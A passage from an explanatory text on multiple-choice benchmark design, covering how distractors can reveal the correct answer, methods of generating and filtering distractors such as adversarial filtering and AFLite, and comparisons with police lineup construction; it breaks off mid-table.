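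The same method works for text. The options Jupiter, Venus, Mercury and Saturn can serve four questions, about which planet has the shortest day, the hottest surface, the shortest year and the lowest density. Whatever probabilities a choices-only guesser assigns to the planets, its expected score is one right answer out of four, or 25%, because the probabilities add up to 1 and each planet is the right answer once.

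This guarantee covers only the options. A stem could still give away the right answer through grammar or a repeated word. The designers must also keep all four questions in the same part of the benchmark, because a model trained on three of them can learn that each planet is correct only once and work out the fourth by elimination. Writing the questions takes more work, because the same options must be plausible for all four.

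### When a distractor is also correct

A distractor made by altering the key may also still be correct. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of a photograph captioned "a man and a child sitting on a sofa". Replacing "child" with "girl" produces a distractor that is true if the child is a girl. They had people check each edited caption against its image and remove any that were still correct.

The risk that a distractor is also correct rises quickly as distractors get closer to the key. Suppose each change independently fails to make an option wrong 5% of the time. If an item has three distractors with one change each, the probability that at least one is also correct is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If each distractor has two changes, it is also correct only when both fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so the probability for the item is about 0.7%. The balanced set with three features, where each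 distractor differs from the key in two, is therefore safer than the copied set in this respect too.

An innocent lookalike causes a similar problem in a lineup. A court sentenced Tony Ford to death in 1993, after refusing his lawyer's request to hire an expert on eyewitness identification. According to the textbook chapter *Eyewitness Testimony*, the psychologist Roy Malpass later found that Ford looked far more like another man, Victor Belton, than like anyone else in the photo spread. If a witness had seen Belton commit the crime and then looked at those photographs, the witness would naturally have chosen Ford.

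Here the police would mistake the witness's wrong choice for a correct one. In a benchmark, when a distractor is also correct, a model that picks it is marked wrong. Neither error shows up in the record. Question writers can more easily prevent their error, because an expert can check every distractor before the test, while the police may not know that a lookalike exists.

### Matching what the stem asks for

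Lineup researchers have long argued that police should choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit. Navon (1992) argued for this in *Selection of lineup foils by similarity to the suspect is likely to misfire*, saying that choosing fillers for their likeness to the suspect would reduce bias only slightly, if at all.

Most of the experiments support matching fillers to the witness's description rather than to the suspect, though not all strongly. Colloff, Wilson and colleagues found that witnesses recognised a guilty suspect less often when the fillers closely resembled him. In another experiment, people from across the United States watched a video of a mock crime and identified suspects more accurately when the fillers matched the description than when they matched the suspect. Lindsay and colleagues found only weak support when 89 students tried to pick out a man who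 had spoken to their class two weeks earlier.

The stem of a multiple-choice question corresponds to the witness's description in a lineup. A distractor should be the type of thing the stem asks for and should match the other options in units, style and approximate length. Ruling it out should require knowledge of the subject.

Suppose the stem asks which hormone lowers blood glucose by moving it into muscle and fat, and the key is insulin. A writer who looks for distractors similar to insulin might choose proinsulin and insulin-like growth factor 1. Three options then contain "insulin", so the key is easy to guess. The two distractors can also lower blood glucose, though more weakly, so an expert could object to the item. A writer who starts from the stem would list other hormones, such as glucagon, thyroxine and oxytocin. None of these shares part of the key's name, and each is clearly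 wrong to someone who knows what it does.

One piece of lineup advice does not carry over to benchmarks. The model of Colloff, Wilson and colleagues implies that police should choose the fillers who fit the description but look least like the suspect. If a writer did this when the key was (high, fast, red), all three distractors would be (low, slow, blue) and the key would be the odd one out. In the hormone item, the writer would choose three hormones that raise blood glucose, and an AI model given only the options could guess that the question was about lowering it. Distractors can differ from the key in whatever the stem leaves open, but they should also differ from each other.

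### Vague stems and fine distinctions

Matching distractors to the stem works only if the stem is detailed enough. Lindsay and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary witness who describes someone short, in their early twenties, with dark hair, an average build and glasses. The officer has to ask before the witness adds that the person was white, and nobody mentions the person's sex. If the police matched fillers only to what the witness had volunteered, they could put the suspect, a white man, in a lineup with three women, three Chinese people and three Black people, all with dark hair and glasses.

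A stem can have unstated assumptions too. "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" doesn't specify how precise the answer should be. If the key is "9 November 1989" and the distractors are "1961", "1975" and "1991", every option fits the stem, but the key stands out as the only full date. The writer should take the missing requirement from the key, just as Steblay and Wells advise police to match fillers to the suspect's basic characteristics when the description is sparse. The writer can also change the stem to "On what date did the Berlin Wall fall?", whereas police can ask a witness for more detail but can't rewrite the description to suit their lineup.

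A stem such as "Which of these statements is true?" allows statements on any subject, so the key is the only guide to what the distractors should look like. A more specific stem is usually better, but with a stem this open, the writer has to match the distractors to the key in topic, length and level of detail, and should use a balanced set to avoid convergence.

Close matching is also unavoidable when a test is about a fine distinction. An item that tests whether a medical student can tell insulin from proinsulin has to offer both. Winoground has to use captions with the same words because it tests whether a model can interpret word order. Lineups rarely have this purpose. A photo spread with both Ford and Belton would have shown whether the witness could tell them apart, but a filler has to be someone the police know is innocent, so they could not have used Belton if he might have committed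 the crime.

A question writer has no such restriction and can put the distinction in the stem. "Which molecule do the cells of the pancreas cut to produce insulin and C-peptide?" requires a test-taker to know what proinsulin is, and the wording rules out insulin and C-peptide. A second item can ask which hormone lowers blood glucose most strongly, with both insulin and proinsulin as options. If the two items use the same options, knowing that one option was modelled on the other doesn't help someone who sees only the options.

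## Writing distractors automatically

A benchmark of 10,000 four-option questions needs 30,000 distractors, so designers seldom write them all by hand. They can borrow answers from other questions, ask a language model for wrong answers, or collect mistakes that people or models have made. In each case, the key and the distractors may come from different procedures, and a guesser who can detect the difference can find the key.

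### Borrowing answers from other questions

The easiest distractors to produce are the correct answers to other questions. A writer composed each one as a correct answer, so its style doesn't distinguish it from the key. But answers drawn at random rarely fit the question, which is how "ballet" became an option in the item about capital punishment.

In *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), Zellers, Bisk and colleagues use a procedure they call adversarial matching to choose borrowed answers that fit the question. They used it to build Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a set of 290,000 questions about scenes from films. Crowd workers looked at a still image and wrote a question, the correct answer and a rationale for that answer. A program then took all three distractors for each question from the correct answers to other questions.

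The program gives every pairing of a question *i* with a borrowed answer *j* a weight:

*W* = log *R* + λ log(1 − *S*)

*R* is the borrowed answer's relevance to the question, which an early language model called BERT estimates as a probability. *S* is the probability that the borrowed answer means the same as the key, which a second model estimates by checking whether either answer implies the other. The constant λ sets how heavily the program penalises similarity to the key.

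Suppose the question is "Why is she holding an umbrella?" and the key is "It is raining". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Borrowed answer | *R* | *S* | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't want to get wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | −2.41 | −0.34 |
| The sun is too strong | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.56 | −0.52 |
| He ordered the pancakes | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.62 | −4.61 |

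The program rejects the pancakes at either setting because they have nothing to do with the question. "She doesn't want to get wet" is practically a second correct answer, and at λ = 1 the program picks the sun instead. At λ = 0.1, the value that Zellers and colleagues used for answers, it picks the faulty option, and would switch to the sun only if *S* were above about 98%. They chose λ by having crowd workers answer 100 questions at each of several settings, and kept a value at which people still got about 90% right. A larger λ would have made the questions easier for both people and models.

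In each round, the program pairs every question with one borrowed answer and uses every answer exactly once. It chooses the pairings that maximise the total weight, rather than picking the best distractor for each question separately. After three rounds, each answer has served once as the key and three times as a distractor. From the second round on, the program also penalises similarity to the distractors a question already has, so that each question's distractors differ from one another.

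Each answer is therefore the key in one of the four items where it appears, however generic or well written it is, so a guesser learns nothing from reading one answer on its own. This guarantee is weaker than in the planets example, where the same four options served four questions. In VCR, each set of four options normally has only one question, and the program chose three of the options to go with it, so a guesser who compares the options may still find signs of how they were chosen.

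Using the relevance score is like choosing fillers who fit the description, and applying the similarity penalty is like excluding anyone who looks almost identical to the suspect. Because λ is small, the penalty mainly affects near-duplicates, so the method is close to plain description-matching.

When Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on VCR's answer options alone, it found 27.7% of the keys, against 25% by chance. They ran the same kind of check on four sets of video questions with wrong answers written by people. Those questions had five options each, so chance was 20%, and BERT found between 33.8% and 45.8% of the keys. The lowest score was on MovieQA, which has only 9,848 training questions. Trained on the same number of VCR questions, BERT scored 25.5%, so training set size doesn't explain its lower score on VCR.

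BERT is weak by current standards, and a better guesser might find more cues. One possible cue is the tags, such as "person1", that workers used to refer to people. When the program moves an answer to another scene, it has to replace the tags, and this sometimes produces nonsense such as "person1 is kissing person1". The relevance score should remove most such answers, but a guesser could recognize any that remain as distractors, because only distractors have their tags replaced.

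Ovcharov tried borrowed keys on the Ukrainian judges' exam, so that every option would be a correct statement of law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without seeing the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. The new set seems less exploitable than the old one, though Ovcharov calls them equally exploitable. The simplest way to exploit the new set is to rule out Sonnet's choice and pick at random from the other three options. This would be right 27.7% of the time, less than 3 points above chance, whereas following Sonnet's choice on the original options beats chance by nearly 14 points. A guesser trained on the new items might do better.

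### Cues that link the question to its answer

Borrowing distractors from the answers to other questions protects a benchmark better when the model can't see the question than when it can. People tend to repeat parts of a question when they answer it, so the key often shares more words with the question than the distractors do.

Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found that the key shared the most person tags with the question in 67.8% of VCR items. One question asks what person1 thinks of person2's dress. The key is that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, while one distractor, "She does not approve," names neither person. Another distractor names both, so counting tags leaves two candidates, of which only the key repeats the word "dress". Because options can tie in this way, a guesser who counted tags would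 not necessarily score 67.8%.

To test how much models depended on the cue, Ye and Kovashka edited 16,154 questions about a single person. They replaced the person tags in the key with pronouns and put the question's tag into the distractors, so that the cue pointed away from the key. Four models lost about 5 percentage points on average. The one that Zellers and colleagues had built for VCR fell from 64.5% to 58.5%. Because the edit reversed the cue rather than only removing it, a loss of 5 points suggests that models used person tags but did not rely on them for most of their answers.

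VCR also has a stage in which models see the correct answer and choose the rationale that justifies it. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) reports that this choice depends mainly on the words a rationale shares with the answer. Three models did only slightly worse without the question.

BERT scored 53.9% on VCR's answers when it could read the question but not see the image. Part of that score reflects legitimate knowledge of what people usually do, but cues like these must account for some of it. Designers who borrow answers should therefore also test models with only the image or other evidence hidden.

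### When a borrowed option is also correct

A correct answer borrowed from another question may also be correct for the new one. Bayram (2026) measured this risk in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, whose benchmark has 12,000 exam questions, each with its five original options and five more from other questions in the same subject. For each question, a program collected up to 100 candidate options from similar questions, and a language model, Gemma 4, had to choose exactly five, even if all the candidates were poor.

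OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 93.7% of 981 questions correctly with five options, and 83.1% of the same questions with ten. If the model knew about 92% of the answers and guessed the rest, fewer lucky guesses would account for less than one point of that 10.6-point drop. It got 115 questions right only with five options, and on 102 of those it picked a borrowed option when given ten.

Many of those borrowed options were probably correct. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions that a filter had flagged as negative, such as those asking which option is *not* an example of something, and by 5.9 points on the rest. If a question asks which animal is not a mammal and the key is "salmon", then "eagle" and "frog" are also correct, as is almost anything borrowed from another question. Reviewers of 200 sampled questions recorded more than one right answer for 47 in one set of records and 31 in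 the other, though 25 of the 31 remain unresolved. Bayram presents the benchmark as a way to study this failure and advises against ranking models with it.

The borrowed options were also shorter, averaging 18 characters against 24 for the originals. A guesser who could reliably recognise the five originals would have a one in five chance of finding the key instead of one in ten, the same as if no options had been added.

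### Asking a language model for wrong answers

MMLU-Pro also increased the number of options from four to ten, but a language model wrote the additional distractors. Its designers also filtered the questions and used expert review. If an item began with four human-written options, the model added six distractors, and someone who could recognise all six would only have to choose among the original four.

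That may be why Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier found about as many correct answers on MMLU-Pro as on the four-option MMLU. It could have ruled out the six added options and then used whatever cues the original four contained.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, describe a more elaborate pipeline called AutoConverter. It takes an image, a question and the correct answer, and returns three distractors. The model GPT-4o plays every role:

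1. Five proposers each suggest distractors for one kind of mistake: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data or being misled by the question.
2. A reviewer criticises the suggestions, and the proposers revise them.
3. A selector picks the three it considers hardest.
4. An evaluator scores from 1 to 5 how confident it is that the item has only one correct answer.
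5. If the score is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, for up to three rounds.

The researchers tested the pipeline on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. The table shows the average accuracy of four models and the evaluator's average score.

| Source of the distractors | Models' accuracy | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.8% | 4.59 |
| GPT-4o with one simple prompt | 46.0% | 4.59 |
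| AutoConverter | 40.7% | 4.69 |
| AutoConverter without the refiner | 37.8% | 4.28 |

The last version looks hardest, probably because more of its distractors are correct answers. So low accuracy alone is poor evidence that distractors are good.

Zhang and colleagues used AutoConverter to turn 20 existing datasets into VMCBench, a benchmark of 9,018 questions. Human annotators checked every question that scored below 5, the top score, and a sample of the rest. Of that sample, 95% were sound. If the same is true of the roughly 7,050 questions that nobody checked, about 350 faulty questions remain, or 4% of the benchmark. More than half of the errors the annotators found came from the original datasets, not from the new distractors.

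These figures measure difficulty and correctness, but an item can score well on both and still reveal its key. In one example, a triangle inside a circle has sides of 8 and 15 inches, its third side is the diameter, and the question asks for the radius. The key is 8.5. AutoConverter offers 23 (adding the two sides), 17 (giving the diameter instead of the radius) and 9.5 (halving 17 incorrectly). Each is a believable mistake. But 17 is twice 8.5, and 9.5 is one more than 8.5, so someone who sees only the options could pick 8.5 as the number they came from.

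Another example has the opposite fault. The question asks what a painting focuses on, and the key is the "idea of Manifest Destiny", the belief that the United States was meant to expand across North America. AutoConverter's three distractors are about untouched landscapes, the sublime in nature, and natural beauty and wilderness, so the key is the only option that isn't about nature. The human-written distractors included "idea of Pastoral Idealism", so at least one other option resembled the key. In both examples the pipeline made each distractor plausible without checking how the four options looked together.

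*SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a single prompt to turn scientific questions and answers into multiple-choice items with four or five options. The prompt rules out trivial errors and unrelated concepts, and requires exactly one correct option. To check 500 of the items, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the options and a simplified question, without the scientific context. It got 22% right, about the same as random guessing.

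That is a good result, because the judge had more information than in a choices-only test. But a strong model can usually answer some science questions from knowledge, so a score this close to chance suggests that the simplified questions left out much of what the originals asked. The judge had no training on the items, and a trained classifier might do better, as one did on MMLU-Pro. In a separate check of 50 converted chemistry questions, three master's students gave an average correctness rating of 0.92 out of 1, so perhaps one in twelve was faulty.

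### Collecting real mistakes

AutoConverter's proposers base distractors on mistakes somebody might make. A question writer can instead collect actual mistakes by asking the question without options and keeping the most common wrong answers. These distractors are plausible because somebody has already believed them. They can also be very attractive, as in the physics test based on known misconceptions.

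Using students' wrong answers as distractors can give away the key if the key comes from another source. Suppose a textbook defines acceleration as "the rate of change of velocity with respect to time", and students supply the distractors "how fast it goes" and "speed times time". A guesser can pick the textbook's wording without knowing any physics. The writer should take the key from a student's correct answer, such as "how quickly velocity changes".

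Distractors taken from AI models' mistakes can also handicap the models that made them. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of the questions correctly without seeing any options, and the distractors include A's wrong answers to the other 40%. Given the options, A picks those wrong answers again and scores 60%. B's wrong answers are different and aren't among the options, so it guesses. With four options, guessing adds 10 points and B scores 70%, though it was no more accurate than A without the options. Collecting mistakes from many models reduces this bias, and leaving out the models being tested removes its most direct form.

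### Recognising who wrote each option

If a person writes the key and a model writes the distractors, a guesser can find the key by telling human writing from machine writing. Zellers and colleagues warned of this in 2018. In the SWAG dataset, people wrote the correct endings to short descriptions and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Its successor, HellaSwag, also has human-written keys and machine-written distractors, which probably helped the trained classifier find most of the keys without the question.

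When the key is written by a human and the three distractors by a machine, a guesser can beat chance even if it often confuses the two kinds of writing. Suppose it labels each option as human or machine writing, making errors independently, and then picks at random among the options it labelled human, or among all four if there are none. If each label has an 80% chance of being right, the guesser finds the key 62% of the time. If each has only a 60% chance, it finds the key 35% of the time, which is still 10 points above chance.

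Models write different distractors from people. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, gave five models questions and correct answers from two university courses and SciQ, a set of science questions. The models often produced the same distractors as each other, but seldom the same ones as the human writers. This was also true of the university exams, which were private, so the models could not have seen the original distractors in training.

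Zotos and colleagues also tested whether the key tends to be the option most common in large collections of text. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, for example, a guesser might choose Paris because people write about it most. For each item, the researchers retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest to the combined options, assigned each passage to the option it most resembled, and counted the passages for each option. The table shows how many percentage points above or below chance a guesser would score by always picking the most common option.

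| Who wrote the distractors | Biopsychology, 3 options | Biopsychology, 4 options | Immunopharmacology | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.9 | +5.9 | +2.4 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3 80B | +8.7 | +13.5 | −0.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 | −5.6 |

With samples of this size, differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance, but the SciQ differences are too large for that. There the rule works well with human distractors and better with Qwen's, but does worse than guessing with those from Gemma and GPT-OSS. So machine-written distractors aren't consistently more or less common than the correct answers. A designer can't correct for the cue without knowing which model wrote the distractors, but a classifier trained on part of the benchmark could learn the cue's direction from the items.

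A human reviewer may not notice this cue. When the researchers asked 106 people which option the public would recognise most widely, their answers did not generally match the options most common in Wikipedia. In some question sets, people tended to choose less common ones.

Human and machine distractors also attract different numbers of wrong answers within the same item. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark on nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood, has questions with one distractor written by an expert and two by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. The expert's distractor drew 22.1% of the errors, while each of the model's drew about 39% on average. Three equally tempting distractors would each draw a third. The model's distractors may be better, or more of them may be partly correct. Mixing the two sources can also make guessing easier, because if a person also wrote the key, a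 guesser who can recognise human writing has only two options left.

In the most direct test of the authorship leak so far, Ovcharov had Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 items from the judges' exam and then pick the key without seeing the question. It was right on 43 items (38.1%), compared with 31 (27.4%) with the examiners' distractors. The sample is small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the result suggests a leak but doesn't establish one.

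### Giving every option the same origin

Having the same person write the key and the distractors isn't enough to hide the key. In the video datasets that Zellers and colleagues examined, people wrote both the right and wrong answers, and BERT still found up to 45.8% of the keys from the options alone. Writers who know which option is meant to be correct describe what happened for the key and make up the rest, and the two kinds of answer read differently. VCR's workers wrote only correct answers, so every option, including the distractors, was originally written as a correct answer. That probably explains VCR's low score better than the fact that people wrote all the options.

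*SEABED* (2026), a Southeast Asian benchmark on reasoning about audio, uses a prompt to try to get the same effect. A language model is told to write the correct option first and then build nine others "to that exact template", changing only details such as which speaker said what. All ten must belong to the same topic, and for each distractor the model must name the mistake that would lead a listener to choose it. The model then has to imagine the audio muted. The set is too weak if the model can still find the correct option or rule out more than two options.

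This should remove differences in length, grammar, topic and authorship. However, the model starts from the key, so changing one detail at a time would create a convergence cue. The prompt includes a warning against options that are "funnelled to the key", but this doesn't ensure that the details balance. The imagined muting isn't a fair test either, because the model has just written the key and can identify it. A second model that has not been shown the key should do the check, preferably after training on other items from the benchmark.

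Designers could also ask one model the question many times without options, then keep one answer that experts judge correct and three that they judge wrong. Every option would then be the same model's attempt to answer the question correctly, so the distractors would fit the question better than borrowed answers and wouldn't differ from the key in authorship. Some clues to the key could remain, for example if the model writes longer or more hesitant answers when it is unsure. The method works only for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Designers shouldn't use the benchmark to rank that model, because the distractors would be its own mistakes.

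## Filtering and auditing distractors for leaks

A classifier may learn to tell distractors from the key, no matter how a designer produces them. Some designers train such a classifier and keep only the distractors or items on which it fails, a method called adversarial filtering. Others audit the finished items and let a person decide what to change.

### Replacing the distractors that a classifier detects

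Adversarial filtering first appeared with SWAG, a 2018 dataset in which each item gives a video caption and four sentences that might come next. The key is the real next caption. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, describe the steps:

1. A language model writes far more wrong endings for each caption than the dataset needs.
2. A program splits the items at random into two parts.
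3. It trains a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the second part, it takes out the wrong endings that the classifier detects easily and puts in others from the surplus.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with a new split each time, until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
6. People read the results and remove any wrong ending that seems realistic.

A police officer could refine a lineup the same way, by showing it to mock witnesses, replacing the fillers nobody picks, and repeating this with new mock witnesses.

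The last step is necessary because an ending can get past the classifier by being a second correct answer. When Zellers and colleagues filtered endings for one set of captions, people at first chose the correct ending only 60% of the time. After several rounds in which workers marked realistic endings and the researchers replaced them, people chose correctly 94% of the time. But the classifier's accuracy rose too, because the endings removed as too realistic had also been hard for the classifier to detect.

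### SWAG, HellaSwag and GoldenSwag

When SWAG came out, people scored 88% on it and the best models scored less than 60%. BERT soon reached 86%.

Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on SWAG without the captions. It picked the right ending 74.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% with the captions. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still scored 60.4%, so the choice of words alone gave away many of the correct endings.

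SWAG's designers had filtered with simple classifiers, so a stronger filter might have prevented this. Zellers and colleagues tested the idea by rerunning the procedure with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% on endings from SWAG's original generator, well above the chance score of 25%, but fell below 30% on endings from OpenAI's first GPT model. A filter can only select from the endings it is given, so it helps little when all of them contain detectable signs of a weak generator.

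HellaSwag, the successor, therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. The researchers also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, where longer endings were easier to detect. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two-sentence endings and 50% on three-sentence ones. The researchers settled on two sentences, which people could still tell apart easily. On the finished dataset of 70,000 items, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%.

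The HellaSwag distractors that fooled BERT in 2019 look poor today. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public validation set. It found grammar or spelling errors in the wrong options of 68.6% of items, but in only 24.1% of the keys. It also found a nonsensical distractor in 85.1% of items, such as one recommending "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. These percentages are based on the model's judgments, which agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

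Chizhov and colleagues also removed the question, or replaced it with the filler text "Lorem ipsum", and found that about 68% of models' predictions stayed the same. Some of the unchanged predictions were wrong. Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, gave the same answer with and without the question on 69% of items, but was right on 43%. Still, at least five of the ten models could answer half of the items without the question, and all ten could answer 18%.

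The same team selected GoldenSwag, the cleaner subset. The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone still found 93% of the keys in it. One likely reason is that removing bad items doesn't change who wrote the options in the remaining ones, so a classifier can still learn to tell the human-written keys from GPT's distractors.

### Removing items instead

Replacing distractors requires a large surplus of them and a newly trained classifier in every round. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, a method that needs less computation and removes whole items instead. A model first converts each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does this only once. In each round, AFLite trains many linear classifiers on random subsets of the items and uses each one to predict the answers to the rest.

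An item's predictability score is the share of these predictions that are right. If an item was left out of training 20 times and the classifiers got it right 18 times, its score is 0.9. The program removes the highest-scoring items above a set threshold and repeats the process until too few items exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, one of the inference datasets on which classifiers had succeeded by reading only half the input. The best model's accuracy fell from 92% to about 62%. Some evidence also suggests that the filter removed real shortcuts. The researchers trained one model on all 550,000 examples and another on the 182,000 that survived, then tested both on three kinds of sentence pair designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. The model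 trained on the filtered data did better on all three, scoring 46% against 28% on one of them. The two models scored similarly on most other tests.

But AFLite's embeddings for SNLI represent both sentences, so a predictable item may be easy rather than leaky. This is less of a problem for a choices-only test, because it hides the part of the item that a test-taker should need.

### Filtering against one model

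Suppose two models each answer 80% of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the 200 items that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores 0% on the new benchmark and the second still scores 80%, though they are equally good. Real models share many of their errors, so the actual distortion is smaller.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the source of the embeddings. Stronger filters made the items harder for nearly all the models. On MultiNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. But almost every model fell several places in the ranking when its own embeddings were used for the filtering, and none rose.

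BERT was still the best model on HellaSwag, even though the dataset's designers had filtered it against BERT. This is consistent with Phang and colleagues' results, since BERT's lead on SWAG was so large that it could have lost much of it and still ranked first.

Filtering also tends to keep faulty items. In Phang and colleagues' study, five people had labelled each inference item, and stronger filters kept items on which those people had disagreed more. Some of these items may be hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, but filtering only on model failure doesn't separate them.

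A filter can also miss leaks that only stronger models find, as Ovcharov found when filtering the Ukrainian judges' exam with Claude Haiku 4.5. The filter rejected any item whose key Haiku picked at least five times out of eight without the question, and kept 68% of the exam. On the kept items, GPT-5.6 still found about half of the keys without the question, while Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance. The filter did remove leaks that most models could find, since eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% on the rejected items without seeing the question.

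The surviving items are also biased against models that resemble Haiku, because the filter keeps items on which Haiku chooses a distractor, and similar models will tend to choose the same one. Ten of the twelve other models chose the same option as Haiku 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from unrelated guesses. Ovcharov advises designers to filter with several models from different companies and accept that fewer items will survive.

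### Pruning for known cues

A designer can instead filter against a list of cues. *Judging by the Cover* uses six: whether an answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. A simple classifier uses only these features to predict whether an answer is correct. The study reports the result as an AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

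The audit covers 15 datasets, counting TruthfulQA before and after cleaning. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | AUC |
|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |
| TruthfulQA after cleaning | 0.528 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 |
| PIQA | 0.509 |

HaluEval's made-up answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, and this difference explains most of its score. The flaw also affects HaluBench, another benchmark, because 10,000 of its 14,900 items come from HaluEval. Length matters less in MedHallu, a medical dataset, where it gives an AUC of 0.710 by itself. In TruthfulQA, the main cue is negation, and removing the two negation features lowers the AUC from 0.715 to 0.592.

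To clean TruthfulQA, the study introduces an algorithm called Audit-Prune. It scores each pair of answers by how strongly the pair supports the pattern that the classifier exploits. Suppose correct answers tend to have more negations and more words, and the classifier gives negations a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.1. In one pair, the correct answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than the wrong one but is 2 standard deviations shorter. The pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 for negations and nothing for length, because its difference in length goes against the general pattern.

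Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier, recalculates every score and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53. It then tries to put back each removed pair and keeps those that don't push the AUC over the limit. This left 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs. Without the recalculation, removing pairs in order of their original scores never brought the AUC below 0.583.

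The method balances the benchmark as a whole, not each pair. In many of the remaining pairs, one answer has more negations than the other, but that answer is about as likely to be wrong as right, so a guesser gains nothing by choosing it.

One experiment suggests that the cleaning removed something models rely on. The researchers had a language model write 131 new questions in which the false answer had the hedges and negations typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. They trained nine classifiers to recognise true answers, using either the full TruthfulQA or the cleaned version. Five did significantly better on the new questions after training on the cleaned version, and none did significantly worse. The accuracy of the one based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 27% to 45%, still below chance. On 131 ordinary questions, the choice of training set made no significant difference for any of the nine.

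The AUC of 0.528 measures only these six features. The trained language model that found 83% of the keys in two-option TruthfulQA may have used other features that remain after pruning. AFLite left an AUC of 0.603 when it kept the same number of pairs, but this comparison favours Audit-Prune, which optimised for the same features used to judge the result. Negation is also partly a legitimate cue, because "no" is often the right answer to a question about a misconception. Pruning therefore changes both the benchmark's wording and which misconceptions it covers.

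### Using language models as inspectors

*BenchMarker*, by Balepur and colleagues, checks each item for three kinds of fault but doesn't try to repair them. It searches the web for the question and answer and has GPT-5 judge whether the item is already online. It tests whether models can pick the correct answer without seeing the question, and it checks the item against the 19 item-writing rules from the study of nursing exams.

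The researchers tested these judgments against 8,042 human labels. Of these, 4,123 were existing labels on student exams. The researchers produced the rest themselves, mostly using one annotator, with a second checking a sample. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Check | Best agreement with people (kappa) |
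|---|---|
| Item already online | 0.44 |
| Guessed question differs from the real one | 0.61 |
| Writing faults in AI benchmarks | 0.53 |
| Writing faults in student exams | 0.48 |

The second row doesn't directly validate shortcut detection, because people judged only whether the question a model guessed matched the real one, not how the model found the key.

The last figure is for an older tool built for such exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best general model on AI benchmarks, scored only 0.33 on the exams. Faults were so rare that a judge who never reported one would have been 93% accurate, while Gemini was 86% accurate. Judging by the published scores, about seven in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a designer who deleted every flagged item would throw away many good ones.

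Balepur and colleagues also compared repaired benchmarks with the originals. GoldenSwag reduced the share of items with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4%, as intended, but grammatical mismatches became more common. MMLU-Pro was worse than MMLU on two counts. In one MMLU-Pro item about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the correct answer is "zero", but a language model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing.

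MMLU-Pro could have a larger share of faulty items than MMLU even if its distractors are no worse, because each item has nine distractors instead of three. If each distractor were as likely to be faulty as in MMLU, and faults were independent, the share of faulty items would rise from 7% to 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%.

| Items with at least one | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Expected from the extra distractors alone |
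|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible distractor | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| Second correct answer | 10% | 22% | 27% |

By this estimate, the added distractors were individually about as good as the originals, or slightly better. The comparison is rough because MMLU-Pro also changed the set of questions, but it suggests that a designer who wants ten options needs much better distractors than one who wants four to keep the share of faulty items the same.

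Language models cannot yet fix such faults reliably. The researchers gave three models TruthfulQA items with a list of the faults found in each, and asked for corrected versions.

| Model | Items with two or more faults, before and after | Items with no faults afterwards | Items with a new fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% → 64% | 32% | 68% |
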